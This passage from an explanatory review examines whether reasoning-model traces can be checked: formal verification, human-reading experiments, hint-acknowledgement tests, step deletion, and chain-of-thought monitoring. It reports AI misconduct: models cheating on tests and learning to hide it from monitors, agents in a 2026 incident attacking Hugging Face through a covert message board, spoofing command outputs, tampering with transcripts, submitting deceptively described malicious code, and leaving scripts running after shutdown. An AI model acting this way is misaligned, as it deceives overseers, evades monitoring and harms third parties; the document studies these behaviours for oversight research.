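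To limit this bias, Zhong and colleagues hide the trace during the first stage, because a translator who sees it may leave out a constraint that it violates. The protection is only partial, because the translator still needs the trace in the second stage and must also add any of its assumptions that are missing from the list. A false assumption can therefore enter the list, which the later checks treat as given. The translator also decides where one step ends and the next begins. Such decisions also affected the counts of behaviours in the studies of sentence labels.

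How much the program can check varies with the subject. On problems from the 2025 American Invitational Mathematics Examination, it handled 80.7% of the checks on compute steps but only 10.8% of those on constraints. On planning tasks for a simulated robot, it handled 62 to 71% of the compute checks and 36 to 43% of the constraint checks. On CLUTRR, a test in which the model works out family relationships from a short story, it handled 2.8% and 0.8%, so a language model did nearly all of the judging.

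Zhong and colleagues measured the reliability of the whole system on the primary-school part of ProcessBench, a collection of maths solutions in which human experts marked the errors. The system accepted 9.7% of the solutions that contained an error and rejected 11.4% of those that didn't. About one in ten of the solutions it accepted was faulty. This makes the system useful for catching mistakes but much less reliable than a validator is expected to be. The problems are also easy to read, and the test again uses human judgements about English steps as its standard.

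The evidence on the translation itself is weaker. A language model scored 400 translations from 1 to 10 on how closely they matched their originals. The average was 7.72 where the system's verdict was right and 7.55 where it was wrong. The difference is in the expected direction but small compared with the standard deviations of 0.57 and 0.81, and the scores also depend on another model's interpretation of the same text.

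Most of the results in *VeryTrace* concern answer accuracy. With the system's feedback, the reasoning model Qwen3-Next-80B-A3B-Thinking improved from 83.3% to 90.0% on the mathematics examination and from 60.3% to 89.3% on the planning tasks. The first gain is just two more problems out of 30, but the second, over 300 trials, is substantial. Replacing the program's checks with language-model judgements lowered scores on the examination and on the medium and large planning tasks, which suggests that the deterministic checks help. These results don't show that the translations captured what the original traces meant, because feedback based on a misreading can still lead a model to a better answer.

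The system also starts from structured text rather than free text. Its prompt for mathematics requires the model to number its steps and list the premises, assumptions and changed variables for each. A reasoning model writes its raw trace before it produces a formatted response, so the system is probably translating something closer to a worked solution prepared for a reader. The format removes some of the ambiguity, but checking the formatted steps reveals little about the raw trace.

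### Starting from the formal trace

Lee, Liaw and Yogatama (2025), in *FOL-TRACES*, avoid the translation problem by working in the opposite direction. Their program builds a random formula in first-order logic, a formal language for statements about objects and their properties, by combining "and", "or", "not" and "implies". It then simplifies the formula one step at a time with SymPy, a software library for symbolic mathematics, and records every intermediate line. Only after that does a language model replace the abstract letters with English names. One of the rules they use is

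¬(α ∨ β) → ¬α ∧ ¬β

which says that if it is not true that α or β holds, then α does not hold and β does not hold. With names filled in, it becomes

¬(Sunny(x) ∨ Breezy(x)) → ¬Sunny(x) ∧ ¬Breezy(x)

The rule holds for any names, so a badly chosen name can make the line odd but not invalid. In *VeryTrace*, by contrast, the formal version is an interpretation of the English, and a mistake in that interpretation can change the verdict.

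The collection has 7.4 million training examples. Because the correct steps are known, a program can also mark a model's attempt to continue a simplification. Lee and colleagues tested five models from the Phi-3 and Qwen2.5 families, all far behind the current frontier. The best of them supplied the last step correctly in 76% of cases and the last two steps in 40%. Researchers still have to decide what counts as following the known steps. The program accepts any step that is logically equivalent to the recorded one. This is lenient, because each line of a simplification is equivalent to the line before it, so a model could pass by copying the previous line unless another check prevents it.

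The guarantee covers only text that a program generated for the purpose, not what a frontier model writes on its way to an answer. Lee and colleagues say they deliberately left out the ambiguity of ordinary language. They also trained a small model from scratch on the collection, so they know all of that model's training text. When they tested it on judging whether formulas are true, it got between 76% and 92% of unseen formulas right, depending on their complexity. They did not examine any traces from this model.

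### Reasoning models with open training data

The Olmo 3 models are a counterexample to the argument from secrecy. Ai2, a non-profit research institute, released them in November 2025, including a reasoning version, together with the training data, the code and copies of the model from different points in training. Olmo 3 is less capable than the frontier models of its time, but it is large and writes long traces in English, and outsiders can inspect nearly everything that went into it.

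Most of the training records missing for a frontier model are available for an open one. A researcher can search the data for a derivation or a reflective phrase, look up what the training rewarded, and read the raw trace on their own computer. But if another language model wrote the worked examples, the sources of that model's text may still be secret.

The release does not include a reference derivation. If an Olmo trace contains the line about the apples, the data may include a thousand similar uses of "half", some meaning half of the remainder and some half of the original number, and counting them doesn't determine which meaning applies in this trace. There is also no interpreted record of the internal computation. Anyone who runs an open model can save every activation, but the activations come without labels. Until someone has worked out what a pattern of them represents, it can't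 be used to check the sentence "so 8 are left".

With open data and code, a researcher could also, in principle, change the traces in the training data, retrain the model and see what happens to its answers. But each repetition is expensive for a model of Olmo's size, and because the traces are in ordinary English, it would be hard to say exactly how the change had affected their meaning.

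## Experiments on how people read reasoning traces

Many checks on large models depend on a person judging English sentences, and users judge traces every day without any checks. Researchers can measure how accurate these judgements are if they have a standard other than a reader's opinion. They have used three: what the model writes when a sentence is missing, whether the final answer is right, and errors they planted in the text.

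### Which earlier sentence does this one depend on?

Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025), in *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, tested whether people can tell how a model uses its own trace. They say that a sentence, the *target*, depends on an earlier one if deleting the earlier one changes what the model writes in the target's place. To find such dependencies, they gave the model the question and the trace up to the target, with one earlier sentence missing, and let it write the next sentence. In symbols, the target s(t) depends on the candidate s(c) if and only if

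M(q, s(1) … s(t−1)) ≉ M(q, s(1) … s(t−1) without s(c))

Here q is the question, M(…) is the next sentence the model writes, and ≉ means "differs in meaning from". The researchers set the temperature to 0, so the software always picks the most probable token instead of drawing one at random. Any difference between the two sentences must therefore come from the deletion.

The researchers removed sentences from traces in which DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-32B had solved 15 school maths problems, and used the results to build 50 multiple-choice questions. Each question showed the problem, the trace up to a target sentence, and four earlier sentences, exactly one of which changes the target when removed. As a hint, participants also saw the beginning of what the model wrote in place of the target after that removal. Eighty people answered all 50 questions. All were native English speakers with at least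 a bachelor's degree, and the best scorers earned a bonus.

In one question, James runs 3 sprints of 60 metres, 3 times a week, and the model has to find the total distance per week. The target is "Each sprint is 60 meters." The candidates are:

- A: "Okay, let's see. James is doing sprints, right?"
- B: a restatement of the problem, including the 60 metres
- C: "Hmm, let me break this down step by step."
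- D: "First, let's understand the components here."

The right answer is C, although B looks like the obvious choice because it contains the number in the target. Without C, the model starts to plan the calculation instead of restating a fact, and its next sentence begins "So first, maybe I should find". Deleting B makes no real difference, presumably because the question also gives the 60 metres.

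Participants got 29.0% of the questions right on average, when guessing would give 25%. The worst scored 12%, the best 48%. A background in science or engineering, a higher degree and experience with AI made no detectable difference, and neither did spending more time on a question. Agreement among participants was not a good guide either. On 25 of the questions, at least half of them chose the same option, and that option was right only 40% of the time. (The abstract gives 42%, but no whole number of questions out of 25 makes 42%, while 40% is exactly ten.)

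The average combines very different results for the two models. Participants got 37.8% right on questions from R1 and 20.9% on questions from Qwen. The Qwen figure is too far below chance to be bad luck, since with 80 people and a standard deviation of 7.3 points, the standard error is only about 0.8 points. Participants evidently shared an idea of which sentences mattered, and it led them to the wrong ones. It is less certain that R1's traces are easier to read in general. There were only about 25 questions per model, and the statistical test allowed for differences between participants but not between questions, so a few unusual questions could explain much of the gap.

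### What the deletion test measures

Some of the "wrong" answers were quite sensible. In another question, Seattle has 20 sheep, Charleston has four times as many, and the target works out Charleston's sheep as 4 times 20. The most popular choice was an early sentence stating the "four times as many" fact. The test counts this as a mistake, but the trace repeats the fact just before the target, so the model still has it when the early sentence is deleted. Deleting one sentence at a time can't reveal a dependence on a fact that appears twice, because all the copies would have to be deleted together.

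This probably affects the whole test, because in school maths problems nearly every fact early in a trace is also in the question. Sentences that state facts will therefore seldom be crucial, and sentences like "let me break this down" will be crucial more often than a reader expects. People might do better on a long problem, where later steps need results that appear only in the trace. The sentence immediately before the target is often the natural one to choose, but the test never offers it as an option, because the model writes that sentence again if it is missing.

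A language model judged whether two sentences had the same meaning by scoring their similarity on a ten-point scale. Levy and colleagues used only the clear cases, counting a score of 2 or less as a change in meaning and 8 or more as no change. They checked 200 of the model's judgements by hand and agreed with all of them, so relying on a model is probably only a minor weakness.

A bigger problem is that the language model compared only the next sentence. If the reasoning model states the 60 metres one sentence later than before, the test records a change even though the derivation is the same. Using temperature 0 makes this worse. If "Each" has a 41% probability of being the next word and "So" has 40%, a very small influence can produce a different sentence, while a deletion that lowers "Each" from 95% to 60% has no visible effect. The test also doesn't record whether a deletion changes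 the final answer.

Predicting the effect of a deletion may also not be part of understanding a text. A person can follow the derivation of James's 540 metres without knowing what the model would have written if "Hmm, let me break this down" had been missing. The same might be true of notes written by another person. The experiment didn't include such notes for comparison, so it can't show that the difficulty is specific to models. Levy and colleagues go further than their data when they call the gap "architectural" and describe reasoning models as a new kind of language user.

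Still, the test does reveal one kind of misreading that matters in practice. In a question about the price of 16 glasses, the trace reaches 64 dollars, and the target sentence is "Wait, is that right?" Most participants thought that this sentence depended on the calculation of the discounted price. It actually depended on a stock phrase 17 sentences earlier, "Okay, let's see", which opens the trace. Without that phrase, the model continued from the same calculation with "Therefore, the total cost should be". A reader would naturally take "Wait, is that right?" to mean that something in the calculation looked doubtful, so a developer who reads traces to find out why a model double-checks some results and not others could easily draw the wrong conclusion.

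### Deciding whether the answer is right

Most users simply want to know whether to believe the answer. Palod and colleagues, whose comparison of raw traces with bare answers was described earlier, tested five conditions with 25 people in each. The participants had finished high school, and the problems came from a very difficult entrance exam for Indian engineering colleges, so that most people could follow an explanation but not solve the problem themselves. Each person judged eight answers from R1, four right and four wrong, and earned 25 cents for each correct judgement.

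One group saw only the problem and the answer. The others also saw R1's raw trace, a summary of that trace by GPT-4o-mini, an explanation of why the answer is correct, or a list of reasons for and against it. DeepSeek-V3 wrote the explanations and the lists afterwards, from the problem and the answer alone. The main measure was

false trust = wrong answers judged correct / all answers judged correct

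| Shown with the answer | Judged correct | False trust | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 57.3% | 47.3% | 60.4% | 54.2% |
| Raw trace | 64.5% | 41.9% | 75.0% | 54.0% |
| Summary of the trace | 58.5% | 43.6% | 66.0% | 51.0% |
| Explanation in favour | 66.0% | 43.9% | 74.0% | 58.0% |
| Reasons for and against | 57.3% | 40.9% | 67.7% | 46.9% |

In the experiment by Palod and colleagues, false trust was highest in the group that saw only the answer and lower in all four of the others. These results don't support their conclusion that traces significantly increase false trust compared with the answer alone, and that only the reasons for and against reduce it. In a footnote, they attribute the high baseline to people's inability to tell right from wrong answers without any explanation. That may well be true, but it would mean that the explanations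 helped.

A later position paper by Kambhampati and colleagues, who include all three of the study's authors, repeats the claim that traces and summaries make users more likely to accept incorrect answers than the answer alone does. In the study, however, people accepted 54.0% of the wrong answers with a trace, 51.0% with a summary and 54.2% with neither. Only the explanation in favour raised the figure, to 58.0%. With a raw trace, people judged more answers correct overall, but almost all of the increase was in answers that were correct.

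This doesn't prove that traces are good for readers. Each of the figures for accepted answers rests on about 100 judgements, so a difference between two groups has a margin of error of roughly 14 percentage points, and more after accounting for each person giving several judgements. The data are compatible with either a moderate increase or a moderate decrease in the acceptance of wrong answers, so the study hasn't shown the harm it is cited for. Palod and colleagues report no significance tests with the table's figures, and the rise from 60.4% to 75.0% for right answers is only borderline significant.

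The study was designed for people who said they could not solve the problem. In this group, false trust was 43.9% with the raw trace, the lowest of the five conditions, and 54.3% with the answer alone. These figures come from even smaller samples, but they show the same pattern.

The percentages also depend on the researchers' decision to make half of the answers wrong. If 90% of the answers had been right, and people had accepted right and wrong answers at the same rates as in the study, false trust would have been about 9% with the answer alone and 7% with a raw trace. Researchers can use the measure to compare ways of presenting an answer, but not to estimate how often people are misled in ordinary use.

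Readers do much better when they can check the answer themselves. *ReTrace* (Felder, Miller and colleagues, 2025) compared plain-text traces with two interactive displays that divide a trace into labelled phases. Each of the 18 participants worked through three problems, one in each format. With the plain text, 17 of the 18 judged the answer correctly, and the displays did not improve on that. *ReTrace* attributes the high scores to easy problems with clear answers. In one problem, Natalia sells clips to 48 friends in April and half as many in May, and the task is to find the total. Anyone who can work out 48 + 24 doesn't need the trace to judge the answer. The study also used only three answers, so a participant who trusted all of them could have scored well if they were right.

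The same people did worse on questions about the trace itself, which suggests that people can be right about the answer with only a vague idea of what the trace contains. When they estimated what share of the plain text the model had spent checking its work, they were off by a median of 14.6 percentage points. With the displays, the median error was 0.3 points, but the displays showed the share, so participants only had to read it off. The reference share came from another language model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, which sorted the lines of each trace into phases based on those that Marjanović and colleagues found in R1's output. Some of the error may therefore be disagreement about what counts as checking. Participants also wrote poorer summaries of the model's strategy from the plain text, with a median score of 1 out of 2, against 1.5 for either display.

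### Noticing errors in the reasoning

In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) planted errors in explanations of moral judgements. Each everyday situation was presented as a picture and a short description, with a model's verdict on whether the behaviour was acceptable. GPT-4V wrote a step-by-step explanation for each. The researchers checked that these explanations were sound, then made versions that left out an important step, added a contradiction, or included an invented detail found in neither the picture nor the description. Each of 800 participants saw one explanation and said whether it contained a factual or logical error, how far they agreed with the verdict, and whether they would trust the system to make similar judgements.

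Participants reported an error in 69.0% of the explanations with a contradiction, 66.3% of those with an invented detail and 39.4% of those with a missing step. They also reported one in 15.5% of the sound explanations, so the share of missing steps they really spotted is lower than 39.4%. Park and colleagues acknowledge that this low rate may be partly because people fill in a missing step without thinking about it, or consider it too obvious to mention. Filling the gap does no harm if the reader wants to know whether the verdict is reasonable, but a reader who takes the text as a full account of how the model got there won't notice that it is incomplete.

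Missing steps were also the hardest error to detect for six models that did the same task, so handing the job to a model doesn't by itself solve the problem. A model found far more of the missing steps when Park and colleagues asked explicitly about the types of error in their taxonomy than when they asked a general question. More specific instructions might also help human readers, but the study did not test this.

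Participants who missed an error gave the system an average trust rating of 3.12 out of 7, close to the 3.23 for sound explanations. Those who reported the error gave it 1.99. Noticing an error may have lowered trust, but low trust may also have led people to look for errors, since nobody was assigned to notice or miss one. People who disliked a moral verdict, for example, may have searched its explanation for faults more carefully than people who agreed with it. Agreement with the verdict correlated strongly with trust in the system (0.82).

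Park and colleagues assigned the tone at random, changing words such as "likely" to "definitely" or "might" and leaving the rest of the explanation as it was. 47.0% of participants reported an error with the neutral wording, compared with 40.5% with the confident wording. Agreement and trust hardly changed. The researchers interpret this as confident language suppressing scrutiny. However, detection averaged about 58% across the three kinds of error, so the lower percentages seem to include responses to sound explanations. Some of the drop could therefore reflect fewer false alarms rather than more missed errors. But the researchers report that the effect was strongest for missing steps, the kind of error people already missed most often.

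These texts were short explanations that GPT-4V wrote on request, and they were much tidier than a reasoning model's raw trace. The results are therefore more relevant to the summaries that companies now show their customers than to R1's traces. Participants also had an advantage over ordinary users, because they were asked about errors and so knew there might be one.

### When a trace feels like an explanation

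Other studies asked people directly how clear they found a trace. Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati (2025), in *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?*, used questions about overlapping periods, such as where a person worked while employed at a certain university. Four groups of 25 people each saw five such questions, accompanied by one kind of text: R1's raw traces, summaries of them, explanations based on them, or short traces that a program assembled. The program's traces name the relation between the two periods, for example "during", and then quote the fact that answers the question.

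On a scale from 1 to 5, people rated R1's traces between 3.3 and 3.5 on whether they could follow the steps, understood the reasoning and saw no major gaps. The program's traces scored between 4.5 and 4.9, and the summaries and explanations mostly fell in between. People rated the mental demand of R1's traces at 4.65 and of the program's traces at 2.31. The researchers call these figures medians, but they look like means. A longer paper, *Interpretable Traces, Unexpected Outcomes* (Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2025), gives R1's averages as 3.39 for interpretability and 4.59 for workload.

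Yet when the researchers trained four small models on each kind of text, three of them answered most accurately after training on R1's traces. The researchers take this as evidence that what helps a model learn differs from what helps a person understand, and they recommend writing separate explanations for users. The result counts against assuming that a clear trace is also the best training material. But the comparison involves only four kinds of text, which differ in length, style and content all at once, so one can't tell which difference mattered for training. R1's traces are also far longer than the two-step traces from the program, and that alone could explain why people found them tiring.

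Participants also rated whether the text helped them understand why the model reached its conclusion, which is close to the end-user reading. The program's traces got 4.86 out of 5 on this, their highest score, but a program wrote them by a fixed rule, so they don't record how any model found the answer. Palod and colleagues asked participants whether the text had helped them understand how the AI got its answer. People said yes for 56.5% of R1's raw traces and for 83.0% of the explanations in favour, which a different model had written without seeing R1's trace. In both studies, the texts that people found most helpful for understanding the model's reasoning had played no part in producing the answer.

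This feeling also went along with accepting the answer. Participants who said a raw trace had helped them accepted 86.7% of the answers, compared with 35.6% for those who said it had not. They judged the answer before they were asked about helpfulness, so some may have called a trace helpful because they already believed the answer. Either way, the feeling of seeing how the model reached an answer was little indication that the answer was right. Judgements were more accurate when people had not found the trace helpful (66.7%) than when they had (55.8%).

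The experiments suggest that readers are reasonably good at judging reasoning text when they can compare it with something else, such as a conflicting statement, a picture, or a sum they can do themselves. They do poorly when they have nothing to compare it with, as when a step is missing or when they would need to know what the model would have written without "Okay, let's see." Reading more carefully may not be enough, since people who spent longer on the deletion questions did no better.

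These results describe how people read traces, not whether the traces are valid or faithful. R1's traces could record the computation exactly and still score 3.4 out of 5 for clarity, because an exact record may be long and tedious. Of the experiments described here, only the deletion test measured how a model uses its trace, and it did so by changing the text and running the model again before participants read anything.

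## Partial checks used on large models

On large models, researchers can do something similar to Levy and colleagues' deletion test without asking anyone to guess. They have no reference derivation for a trace, but they can establish one fact about how the answer came about, such as that a hint changed it, that removing a step changed it, or that the model took a certain action. They can then check the trace against that fact rather than a reader's opinion, although someone still has to decide whether the two conflict.

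### Planting a hint

An experimenter asks a model a multiple-choice question twice, adding a hint the second time, such as "a professor thinks the answer is B". If the model picks C without the hint and B with it, the hint has probably changed the answer. The experimenter then checks whether the trace mentions the hint. Yanda Chen and others at Anthropic tested reasoning models this way in *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025). DeepSeek-R1's traces mentioned the hint in 39% of the cases where the model had followed it.

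The method supplies a small part of the missing record of what produced the answer, which is needed to judge faithfulness. If the model switches to the hinted answer, the hint probably influenced it, and the experimenter can tell this without interpreting the reasoning text. The influence is not certain because a model that wavers between two answers might switch after any addition to the question. Adding an irrelevant sentence instead of the hint would show how often that happens. The experimenter still has to decide which traces count as acknowledging the hint.

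*Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (Young, 2026) shows that this decision matters a great deal. Young collected 10,276 cases in which one of twelve downloadable models had switched to the wrong answer that a hint suggested, and he labeled every trace with three automatic classifiers. The first searches for 38 text patterns, such as "the professor suggested". The second, which Young calls the pipeline, runs the same search and sends traces without a match to three language models, which decide by majority. In the third, Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether the hint had served as a reason for the answer.

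The pattern search found an acknowledgement in 74.4% of these same traces, the pipeline in 82.6% and Sonnet in 69.7%. The pattern-search figure is doubtful, because Young's breakdown by kind of hint works out to about 82% overall for that classifier. For the other two, the breakdown matches the total. For R1 alone, the pipeline gives 94.8% and Sonnet 74.8%. Neither is directly comparable with Chen's 39%, because the prompts, the model version and the classifier all differed. Even so, 39% to 94.8% is a wide range for a figure that people quote as a property of the model.

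Young measures how well the pipeline and Sonnet agree with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the share of traces on which the two classifiers gave the same verdict, and p_e is the share on which they would agree if each gave its verdicts at random in its usual proportions. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. For hints like the professor's, the classifiers agreed on 56.5% of the traces, only slightly more than expected by chance. The pipeline accepted 97.3% of these traces and Sonnet accepted 53.9%, so by chance they would agree on 0.973 × 0.539 + 0.027 × 0.461, or about 53.7%. Kappa is therefore (0.565 − 0.537) / (1 − 0.537), or 0.06.

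| Kind of hint | Traces | Pipeline accepts | Sonnet accepts | Same verdict | κ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Somebody favours an answer (sycophancy) | 2,034 | 97.3% | 53.9% | 56.5% | 0.06 |
| The model supposedly gave this answer before (consistency) | 650 | 68.6% | 35.5% | 50.9% | 0.11 |
| The answer appears in data attached to the question (metadata) | 1,531 | 60.4% | 69.9% | 70.7% | 0.36 |
| The answer comes from an improper source (unethical) | 3,232 | 88.4% | 79.4% | 82.3% | 0.35 |
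| The answer appears in the grading code (grader) | 2,829 | 80.6% | 77.7% | 80.8% | 0.42 |

With the sycophancy hints, the pipeline accepted 883 traces that Sonnet rejected, while Sonnet accepted only 2 that the pipeline rejected. The choice of classifier also changes which model looks most faithful. Qwen3.5-27B ranks first of the twelve under the pipeline, with 98.9%, but seventh under Sonnet, with 68.3%. OLMo-3.1-32B rises from ninth under the pipeline to third under Sonnet. But Seed-1.6-Flash is last under both, and DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale is in the top two under both.

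In one of Young's examples, two classifiers disagree about a trace that opens with "The professor suggested answer B", continues with a careful analysis of the chemical properties, and ends with "I also arrive at B". The pattern search finds "professor suggested" and counts the hint as acknowledged. Sonnet treats the chemistry as the reason for the answer and the professor as a passing mention, so it counts the hint as not acknowledged. Young finds both readings defensible, because the pattern search checks whether the trace mentions the hint, while Sonnet checks whether the reasoning depends on it.

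Neither classifier uses all the information in the experiment. The model gave a different answer without the hint, and B is wrong, so a sound and independent analysis would not have ended at B. The trace names the professor, but the word "also" is misleading because it implies that the analysis reached B independently. An experimenter could have the professor suggest C instead. If the chemistry then leads to C, the analysis depends on the professor's suggestion. If it still leads to B, something about the hint other than the letter caused the switch.

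Young goes a little beyond his data when he attributes the gap between classifiers to different definitions rather than measurement error. He has no human labels, so it is unclear how many of the 883 disputed traces result from the stricter definition and how many from Sonnet misreading the text. At least one of his examples may be a misreading. A model given a metadata hint writes that answer D fits "the expected format", and Sonnet classifies this as an implicit reference to the hint, though the phrase could be about exam questions in general. Young suggests having people label a sample, or removing the passage about the hint to see whether the answer changes.

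A low rate of acknowledgement also doesn't mean the rest of the trace is inaccurate. Young cites work by Kerem Zaman and Shashank Srivastava, who found that a trace can be faithful without mentioning the hint. A hint might lead the model to try option B first, and the steps it then writes may be the ones it uses. The reader still wouldn't know why the model started with B, which is the most important thing about that answer.

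### Removing or resampling steps

A hint test checks the influence of something the experimenter added. To test the steps a model wrote itself, researchers can remove one, let the model continue, and see whether the final answer changes. Quanta Magazine describes a 2025 paper that used this method, from Northeastern University and the University of California, Berkeley, co-authored by Weiyan Shi. In leading downloadable reasoning models, between 30% and 60% of the steps had "minimal causal impact" on the answers to mathematics questions. According to the magazine, cutting out half of them barely hurts performance. Shi concludes that the trace may not be linked to the final output, so people should review it carefully.

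Deletion leaves a text the model might never have produced. *Thought Anchors* (2025), by Paul Bogdan and others, uses resampling instead. The researchers have the model write a new sentence in place of the original and continue to the end, and they repeat this many times. They then compare the final answers that follow the original sentence with those that follow a sentence of different meaning. Suppose 80 of 100 continuations reach the right answer after the original sentence, "Let me count the cases where they don't meet", but only 50 of 100 do after a different one. The original sentence then raised the chance of success by 30 percentage points. Because the comparison uses many continuations, it can detect influences too small to show in a single run.

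The sentences with the most influence tended to be plans, or places where the model switched approaches. Lines of calculation had less influence, possibly because the plan largely determines the calculation. Once the plan is to multiply 17 by 6, nearly every resampled version of the next line contains 102.

These methods establish that the text has an effect, without relying on anyone's interpretation of it. Kambhampati and colleagues, who object to most interpretation of traces, explicitly exempt *Thought Anchors* because it studies how the text helps the model rather than what a user should understand by it. However, a sentence's influence does not establish whether it is meaningful or merely decorative.

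A step with no influence on the answer may still be a real check. For example, a trace might contain "17 × 6 = 102. Check: 10 × 6 + 7 × 6 = 102." Deleting the check changes nothing because the first result was right, but if that result had been 112, the check might have led the model to correct it. The experimenter can find out by writing 112 into the trace and seeing whether the model corrects it. Repeated facts cause the same problem as in the deletion test with human readers. The 30% to 60% may therefore include passed checks and duplicates as well as padding, and we can't tell from that figure how much there is of each.

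Text can also affect a model's answer without meaning anything to a reader. Quanta mentions a 2024 paper from New York University in which strings of dots worked in place of a readable chain of thought. If the dots raise accuracy, deleting them should lower it, so a removal test would show that they matter, even though a person can't understand anything from them. Similarly, the sentence about cases where they don't meet could raise accuracy because the model starts using that method, or because any sentence beginning with "Let me" makes it start over.

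An experimenter can better test what a trace means to the model by predicting the effect of a particular edit. If "21" in a trace means 21, and a later step adds 4 to it, then changing it to 22 should turn a 25 into a 26. If the plan to count the cases where they don't meet means what it appears to, changing it to the cases where they do meet should produce a count of those cases. When many such predictions come true, that is strong evidence that the model uses the words roughly as a reader would. But the predictions depend on the experimenter's reading of the sentence, and some sentences don't yield any. For example, no one can say exactly how changing "this looks suspicious" to "this looks odd" should affect a calculation.

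### Comparing the trace with an action

Reading traces is most promising when a model takes actions, because the reader can compare the text with a record of what happened. For example, a trace might contain a plan to delete a file, and the file then disappears. OpenAI researchers led by Bowen Baker used this kind of comparison in *Monitoring reasoning models for misbehavior and the risks of promoting obfuscation* (2025). During training on programming tasks, a model learned to cheat, for instance by making a program exit before the tests had run. Its traces often contained the plan in plain words. A second language model that read the traces caught considerably more of the cheating than one that saw only the actions.

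The standard here is whether the model cheated, which one can settle by examining the code. The trace is useful because it predicts or draws attention to the cheating, and the monitor doesn't need to know which part of the trace caused what. But when the researchers went on to penalise traces in which the monitor found cheating, the model learned to cheat without writing about it, so training broke what had been a real connection between the model's text and its conduct.

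In *Chain of thought monitorability* (2025), Tomek Korbak and 40 co-authors, many from the leading AI companies, make a more general case for monitoring reasoning text. The trace is the model's only memory on a long task, so intermediate results have to appear there, where a monitor can see them, though not necessarily in a readable form. The researchers expect today's models to write mostly readable text because those models learned from human writing. They call the opportunity to monitor this text "fragile" and ask developers not to destroy it through training.

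### The agents that attacked Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents at OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) analysed about 1,300 transcripts with their raw traces, and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged. Wijk and Cotra work for METR and Greenblatt for Redwood Research, both AI safety organisations. The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test in which each agent must exploit a specified weakness in a program to retrieve a piece of data called the flag. Many of the tasks were accidentally impossible. Agents that were meant to be isolated found that they could leave each other messages in the names of directories they created in a shared software store. About 1,200 of them used this message board, and about 700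 joined the attack.

Some of these claims hardly depend on traces. Anyone with a copy of the store can count the messages in the directories, and Hugging Face can compare the account of the intrusion with its own records. The messages also show the pressure on agents to take part in risky experiments. One recruiter told an agent that it had nothing to lose and asked it to "please honor commit". A message like this is an action regardless of what the trace before it contained, because another agent received it.

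The logs are not fully independent of the agents, however. The agents found a way to appear to run one command while running another, and at least 96 transcripts contain results falsified in this way. In one, the command shown should have printed REAL and then paused, but the log shows SPOOFTEST returned immediately. Wijk and colleagues found only small, obvious tests of the technique and can't rule out that they missed better-hidden ones. Agents had also gained administrator rights over the message store by the time OpenAI copied it, although the investigators think the agents probably didn't alter much. Records the agents couldn't edit, such as Hugging Face's, are therefore better evidence.

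Other claims rest on traces and actions together. The first agent to use the message board wrote "Could communicate via cache names!" in its trace and then posted a request for help. Another noted in its trace that the board was overcrowded, considered asking others to post inside a directory of its own, and then created and announced that directory. In both cases the action matched the trace that preceded it, so a monitor reading the traces would have known what the agents were about to do.

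In a short summary published a day later under the same title, Greenblatt (2026) reports that within four hours the agents had a general method for producing the flags. They could have submitted the flags and received full marks, because OpenAI's scoring didn't check how an agent had obtained its flag. Instead, they spent days looking for ways to make the cheating look legitimate. According to their traces and messages, the agents had read the ExploitGym paper and expected the scorer to go through their transcripts. No log directly records what the models believed, but this belief would explain behaviour that is otherwise very strange. Anyone who dismisses the traces needs another explanation for it.

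The motive for the attack is harder to confirm. Wijk and colleagues say that the agents seemed mainly to want to understand the scorer, not to steal answers. A log shows which files an agent downloaded, but records of other ExploitGym runs could serve either purpose. A stolen solution is no use for an impossible task, which gives the claim some indirect support. Otherwise, the claim depends on the reasons the agents gave in their traces. Greenblatt says that the investigators analysed these reasons and that learning about the scorer was the most common. The motive for the agents' apparent self-sacrifice is also hard to confirm. The records show that agents near the end of their budgets set up scripts to send information about the scorer to the board after they had shut down, and that these scripts could not help the agents that set them up. In one trace, the agent describes this as altruistic.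 But others had also asked the agents to do such things, and one researcher told the investigators that the agents had had some training in collaboration, so habitual compliance would explain the scripts equally well.

Claims that something was absent from the traces are the weakest. In the cases Wijk and colleagues saw, the agents' written reasons for tampering with transcripts always concerned the automatic scorer and never people. The investigators note that OpenAI tries to avoid training on traces, which makes the absence of reasons concerning people more informative than it would be without that effort, though the search could have missed such reasons.

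Agents based on another language model, GPT-5.6 Sol, did most of that search because the transcripts, which often ran to millions of tokens, were far too long for the investigators to read. The investigators could check only some of the results. These reviewers often adopted the point of view of the agent they were reading about. In one case, an agent had submitted malicious code to Hugging Face with a harmless-sounding description. The first reviewer's account didn't make clear that this was deceptive, and a second reviewer suggested that the first might have overstated the problem, since other agents had approved the plan. Comparing the code with its description can settle whether the description was false, but there is no such test for how many agents were interested in tampering with their transcripts. One classifier put the share at 20% or more, and looser criteria gave around 50%. Young's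 rates similarly depended on what counted as acknowledging a hint.

The investigators also had trouble with the language. They paraphrased many passages because OpenAI limited how much raw text they could publish, and they marked the places where they were unsure of the original meaning. For some time they thought "PHASEONE" in the traces was a stage of a joint project. On their third visit, with a fuller set of transcripts, they learned that it was an agent's name. They could correct this misreading because they could trace each message to whoever had posted it, but a misread motive can't be checked that way.

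### What a monitor needs and what a user needs

The two sides of this dispute often mean different things by a "reliable" trace. Suppose a model cheats in 50 of 1,000 runs, and its traces mention cheating in 40 of those runs and in 10 of the honest ones. A monitor that flags every mention catches 80% of the cheating, and 80% of its flags are correct. These figures depend only on how well the text predicts conduct, so they would be the same if every trace were an invalid derivation, or if the mention of cheating had played no part in causing the cheating.

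A user deciding whether to believe an answer needs a valid derivation, or at least an honest account of where the answer came from. A monitor looking for undue influence can send the answer for review just because the trace mentions the professor. But the same trace also mentions a careful analysis, which gives a chemistry student a bad reason to believe a wrong answer.

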